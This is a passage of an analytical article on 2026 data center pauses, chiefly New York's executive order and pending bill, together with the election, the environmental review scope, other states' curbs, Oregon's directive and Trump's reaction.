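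Hochul's Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, promised to repeal the pause, according to Viera (2026) in *Data centers became decisive issue for NYS voters*. He pointed to his own Nassau County, where data centers must have water circulation systems. He blamed high energy prices on clean energy projects and limits on fossil fuels. In a debate, he asked Hochul why she hadn't brought everyone involved together to work out a policy, "instead of saying no to the fastest-growing industry in the world".

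Hochul won by about 1.2 million votes, roughly triple her margin in 2022. Her share of the vote rose in all 62 counties, and she won eight that she had lost four years earlier, including Nassau.

Supporters of the pause took the election result as an endorsement. Viera's article called data centers a "decisive issue", and Liz Moran of Earthjustice said in a statement on readMedia that the election "confirmed that Governor Hochul did the right thing". The result makes it hard to argue that the pause was a political mistake, but it is weak evidence that the pause won Hochul many votes.

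One reason is that Democrats did well across the country, largely because of Trump. *Gov. Hochul won with a mandate from voters* (Campbell, 2026) cites an October Marist University poll in which 47% of likely New York voters said their vote for Congress was mostly a vote against Trump, while only 18% said theirs was mostly for him. More than 60% of the state's voters viewed him unfavorably, and Hochul's advertisements often included a clip of Blakeman saying he would "never be disloyal" to the president. Trump also headlined a rally for Blakeman in Syracuse just before voting began.

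In 2018, the last midterm election with Trump in office, Democratic Governor Andrew Cuomo won reelection by 23 points without a data center moratorium.

Hochul's advertisements promoted free school meals and energy rebates as well as the pause, and millions of households received rebate checks of up to $200 shortly before the election. A few days later, she said voters wanted her to address affordability, housing, energy resilience, climate change and childcare. She didn't mention data centers, although some of those subjects overlap with them.

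The timing and geography of her gains don't suggest that data centers caused them either. She led by only 50 to 41 in Siena's September poll, taken two months after the order, so the pause hadn't produced a landslide by then. Cleanview counted only 25 planned data centers, so she must have gained in dozens of counties where nobody was planning one. People in those counties may have worried about their electricity bills, but a national swing against Trump's party is a simpler explanation.

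### Will Hochul sign the Legislature's bill?

Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto the Responsible Data Center Development Act. She does not appear to have signed it yet, but she seems likely to. On 4 December she published an op-ed about her plans for data centers. Earthjustice responded the same day in *AI Data Centers Must Bring Their Own NEW, RENEWABLE Energy* (2026), praising her for "indicating she will sign" the bill and end New York Power Authority subsidies for data centers.

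Earthjustice has campaigned for the bill, so it has a reason to treat a hint as a commitment. But its statement also criticized Hochul's energy plan at length, and the group would gain little by inventing a concession.

This would be a big change from the summer. In July, Hodgson Russ expected a veto, and *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation that could impact* (Burns, 2026) described the bill as on the back burner while the order was in force. The Legislature passed more than 750 bills in its 2026 session, and by early September the data center curbs topped the list of those awaiting Hochul's decision (Hughes, 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*). In late October she still hadn't taken a position.

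The bill's requirements might change even after the governor signs it. New York governors often sign a bill after legislative leaders agree to change it, and the Legislature passes the changes the following year. The bill's sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, told Axios in July that she expected talks with the governor's office to produce clearer guidelines for public hearings. The bill's text on the New York State Senate website requires a large data center to explain at a hearing how it will reduce harm to the host community. The company would also have to pay for the hearing, including the costs of participating state agencies.

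The talks could also change more important provisions, such as the 20 MW threshold or the required shares of renewable power. Technology companies would have good reason to lobby for such changes.

If Hochul signed the bill in December and it took effect immediately, its pause would last until December 2027, about five months after her target for ending the order's pause. The DEC report required by the bill could arrive as late as mid-2028. A developer with a 60 MW project would have to wait for both pauses to end. The bill would also cover Blockfusion's 25 MW first phase in Niagara Falls, which is small enough to fall outside the order if DEC considers it separately from the full campus.

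The bill could affect existing data centers too. Burns notes that it might have consequences for those with water-intensive cooling.

The bill's renewable power requirement matters more now that Hochul has repeated her promise to make large data centers bring their own power or pay a premium. In a joint report, Earthjustice and the Better Data Center Project forecast that gas will supply about 80% of the power from such projects over the next five years. Earthjustice wants every AI data center to add enough new renewable energy to match its full demand from the day it opens. The bill would require less than that even if it passed unchanged, because its requirement phases in and stops at 90%.

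### Progress on the study

The state's study of data centers, the GEIS, is moving slowly. On 1 December, the state was still reviewing the effects of data centers, according to *New York reviews AI data centers as report warns of a rush* (2026). The Public Service Commission issued a draft scope in September, setting out what the study would cover, but no final scope appears to have followed.

The New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment On Data* (2026) warns that the GEIS can't investigate anything the final scope leaves out. If the scope omits the danger that diesel generators pose to nearby homes, for example, the state could finish its study and lift the pause without having examined that risk.

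The commission originally gave the public 30 days to comment, until 20 October. It then extended the deadline by two weeks, to the day after the election, according to readMedia's *STOP THE RUSH TO BUILD AI DATA CENTERS!* (2026). The 120-day period that the 56 legislators wanted would have run until mid-January.

Protesters outside the commission's technical conference on 28 October asked the state to follow the example of its review of fracking, a method of extracting gas from shale. That review included public hearings at this stage. The example would alarm developers, because New York withheld permits for large-scale fracking from the start of the review in 2008 until it ended with a ban in 2015. Hochul says she wants data centers to return, so a ban seems unlikely this time. But a temporary pause that depends on an environmental study can last for years.

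readMedia reports that New York City's government has also criticized the draft scope. The city's criticism is harder for Hochul to dismiss than campaigners' complaints, because NYISO forecasts that the city would be the first part of the state to run short of electricity.

Some critics think the draft is too vague as well as too narrow. Irene Weiser is a legislator in Tompkins County, where TeraWulf wants to build a data center in the town of Lansing. In *Control data center buildout before it controls us*, she calls the draft a "laundry list of topics" that doesn't specify what data the state must collect, how it will analyze the data or what would count as a significant effect. She also objects that the draft repeatedly uses "may" where the public would expect "must", including for cumulative effects and for the consequences if a developer breaks its promises.

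A draft scope is a plan for the analysis, so some vagueness is normal. *New York data center review will examine utility costs, water and neighborhood* reported that the draft promises to separate the effects of construction from those of operation, consider alternatives and examine harm that can't be avoided or reduced. The review would also consider whether the proposed changes support the state's climate law. Earthjustice thinks that is too weak because the law requires, rather than recommends, zero-emission electricity by 2040.

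Weiser also objects that the state is already encouraging towns to ask for at least $1 million per megawatt before anyone has studied the environmental effects. Hodgson Russ notes that Hochul's order gave the state's economic development agency 60 days to finish its guidance on these payments but set no fixed deadline for the study. Weiser worries that poor communities will feel pressure to accept pollution in exchange for money they badly need, and she compares the payments to a bribe. The guidance may still help towns that would otherwise accept much less, but a town can't know whether the payment is fair until it knows how the data center will affect its air and water.

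Developers aren't waiting for the state to finish. TeraWulf planned an open house about its Lansing project for 1 December.

### Is the split between the parties?

Restrictions on data centers have come from both parties. In Gallup's May survey, seven in ten Americans opposed a data center in their area, which is more than either party could account for alone.

Maine nearly became the first state with a moratorium. In April, its legislature approved a freeze until October 2027 on data centers needing more than 20 MW, during which a state council would study their effects on the grid, bills, air and water. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it on 24 April to protect jobs tied to a project already underway, according to Reuters' *Factbox-A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill* (2026).

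The Maine bill was stricter on size than Hochul's order, but the two were otherwise similar, and both included a pause of about a year or more and a study. The two Democratic governors reached opposite decisions within three months. Mills had a project underway to protect, while most of New York's projects were still proposals.

Reuters counted a dozen other states that were considering curbs at the time. Republicans controlled the legislature and the governor's office in five of them, where lawmakers had introduced these bills:

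| State | What the bill would stop | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | County and city permits for new data centers | Until 1 March 2027 |
| New Hampshire | Construction of new data centers | One year |
| Oklahoma | Construction of new data centers | Until 1 November 2029 |
| South Carolina | State and local permits, approvals and incentives for new data centers | Until 1 January 2028 |
| South Dakota | Construction or expansion of hyperscale data centers | One year |

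Of the five bills, only South Dakota's is limited to hyperscale sites, according to Reuters' summary, so the other four could stop smaller projects that New York's order allows. Oklahoma's moratorium would last more than three years. None of the five bills appears to have become law, and any legislator can introduce one, including a member of the minority party, so they are better evidence that the idea has spread than that Republican leaders support it.

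By late October, at least 15 states besides New York were considering a ban or moratorium, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count that Campbell cites. The total had grown little since April, but the counts may use different definitions. Reuters counted a Michigan resolution that would pause only state incentives and a Virginia bill that would make local approvals wait for certain grid connections.

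Texas offers better evidence of Republican support for limits because Governor Greg Abbott has acted. He first called for a ban on data centers in rural neighborhoods and for the industry to pay more of its infrastructure costs, then paused approvals statewide in August. Ron DeSantis's law on electricity costs in Florida is a milder example.

Trump was right that most data center construction is in Republican states. CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections* (2026) cites Cleanview's finding that predominantly Republican states have 75% of the data centers under construction and 80% of those planned. This also helps explain why Republicans there are under pressure, since a voter in rural Texas is more likely than one in Manhattan to have a data center proposed nearby.

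The party split is much clearer in Congress. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member on AI policy, from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The parties' averages were close on the other four subjects: safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, and national security.

Members of Congress disagree about data centers largely along party lines, much more than voters and governors do. A governor has to deal with a particular site, its neighbors and their electricity bills, while most members of Congress can support data centers in general. Republican members have also had a president of their own party urging them to do so.

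### What Oregon paused

On 8 September, Oregon's Democratic governor, Tina Kotek, signed an executive order that paused new data center developments on state-owned land, Sierra reported. She also said she supported a statewide moratorium on construction and asked legislators to act, but the request didn't stop any projects.

The September order probably had little immediate effect. Most of Oregon's large data centers are east of the Cascade Mountains. The planner for Morrow County, one of the main hubs, didn't think any of the county's upcoming projects involved state land. Amazon was going ahead with another data center in the county, and the state's environmental regulator had just opened public comment on the project's air permit.

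By the third week of October, Kotek had gone much further and issued a directive pausing data center permits statewide, according to Heatmap News' *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026). The directive was much closer to New York's pause because it could stop a project on private land. It is unclear from the article which permits the directive covers, whether it has a size threshold, or when it ends, so the two states' measures are hard to compare in detail.

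The city of Umatilla, in eastern Oregon, responded by declaring a state of emergency. Five of the six city council members voted for the resolution, which cited "the threat of widespread financial loss", a ground for declaring an emergency under Oregon law. The resolution calls for "immediate reconsideration" of Kotek's directive and authorizes the city manager to work with lawyers and other governments on challenging it, including in court. Heatmap News believed this was the first time a local government had declared an emergency or threatened to sue over a statewide pause on data center permits.

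Umatilla has more than 20 data center projects in operation or development, about a fifth of Oregon's total. City manager Dave Stockdale told the council that the pause put millions of dollars in tax revenue at risk. But other staff said the city's reserves were healthy. They were more worried that the pause would complicate borrowing for a new police station and delay the city's long-term plan.

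The "emergency" was therefore about future income, not an immediate shortage of cash. The loss is still real and gives some support to Trump's warning about lost tax revenue. A city that has planned its budget around data centers will suffer more from a pause than one that has none. New York has no real equivalent. The closest is probably Genesee County, whose development agency has plans for its fee from the STAMP project but doesn't yet depend on it.

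Umatilla's threat also shows that the most determined opponent of a state pause may be a town that wants data centers rather than the federal government. Towns have a weaker legal position than the federal government because they get their powers from the state. But they can show a court a specific loss, and they don't have to justify federal involvement.

### Trump and the midterms

Trump kept supporting data centers after his exchange with Hochul in July, and his language became harsher. At a White House event in mid-August, he said that if he were a mayor or governor with a chance to get an AI plant or data center, he would "absolutely want it", because the jobs and taxes were "enormous". *Trump keeps embracing data centers even as they become toxic in midterm* (Bedayn, Levy and Bauer, 2026) reported the remark and noted that no candidate in a competitive race was using that message. Trump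 did say data centers needed "a little public relations help".

Republican campaign officials were more worried about data centers than Trump was. The National Republican Senatorial Committee warned in a memo that they were "the anchor hanging around" the neck of Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. His Democratic challenger, Sherrod Brown, had spent millions of dollars on ads calling Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio".

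In his 31 August post, Trump claimed that the only reason to refuse a data center was wanting to be "backwards and poor". He said communities that wanted to be "successful and rich", with much lower taxes and plenty of jobs, should "let Data Reign". He added that China "could not be happier with this anti Data Center movement", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump mocks data center opponents as wanting to stay ‘backwards and poor’* (2026).

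The claim that this is the "only reason" to refuse is false. Residents object to noise, diesel exhaust, water use and higher electricity bills, and some live in towns where a data center would bring few permanent jobs. The promise of lower taxes is more plausible, since Loudoun County, Virginia, has lowered its taxes this way, but a town that gives a developer a large tax exemption may benefit much less.

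Some Republicans were campaigning on the opposite message. In Wisconsin, Tom Tiffany, the Republican candidate for governor, released an advertisement that called his Democratic rival "Data Center David Crowley" and used a clip of him praising AI and data centers. Crowley responded that communities shouldn't have to accept a data center they don't want.

Raw Story's *Trump creates new problems for Republicans with overnight post on hot-button issue* (2026) reported that Trump posted again at 1:37 AM on 21 October, less than two weeks before the election, urging technology companies and local governments to "make deals" that would benefit both. New York's guidance on community payments is meant to encourage similar deals, but a developer who makes one with a New York town may still have to wait for a state permit.

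Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on ads against data centers, according to Newsweek. Husted lost his seat to Brown. In South Carolina, Democrat Annie Andrews defeated a Republican senator she had called "Data Center Darline" in her ads.

Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost, or 87%, were AI boosters, and concluded that the strongest supporters of AI were the most likely to lose. The figures don't establish this, because many Republicans who kept their seats may be boosters too, since the party as a whole leans toward supporting data centers. To show that supporting AI lost them votes, Newsweek would have to compare the defeated boosters with less enthusiastic Republicans in similar districts. In the Senate, only two of the five defeated Republicans had booster scores, which is 40%, though the article gives the share as 60%.

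One of the 13 was Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania, who had drafted a bill in June to make it easier for towns to refuse data centers. His defeat suggests that either the scores leave out a lot or drafting such a bill wasn't enough to save a Republican in 2026. As with Hochul's win, voters' anger at Trump and high prices could explain most of the results even if data centers had no effect.

Congress has the clearest federal power to override New York's pause, and the party friendlier to data centers lost seats in both chambers in the election. Members who believe that data centers caused their colleagues' defeats will probably be reluctant to force them on a state, whether or not they are right.

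Trump's demand that New York reverse its decision "IMMEDIATELY" has had no visible follow-up. He appears to have made no new public statement about the state's pause between the election and early December. The closest thing to an official position is Kevin Hassett's much milder remark in November about respecting local decisions.
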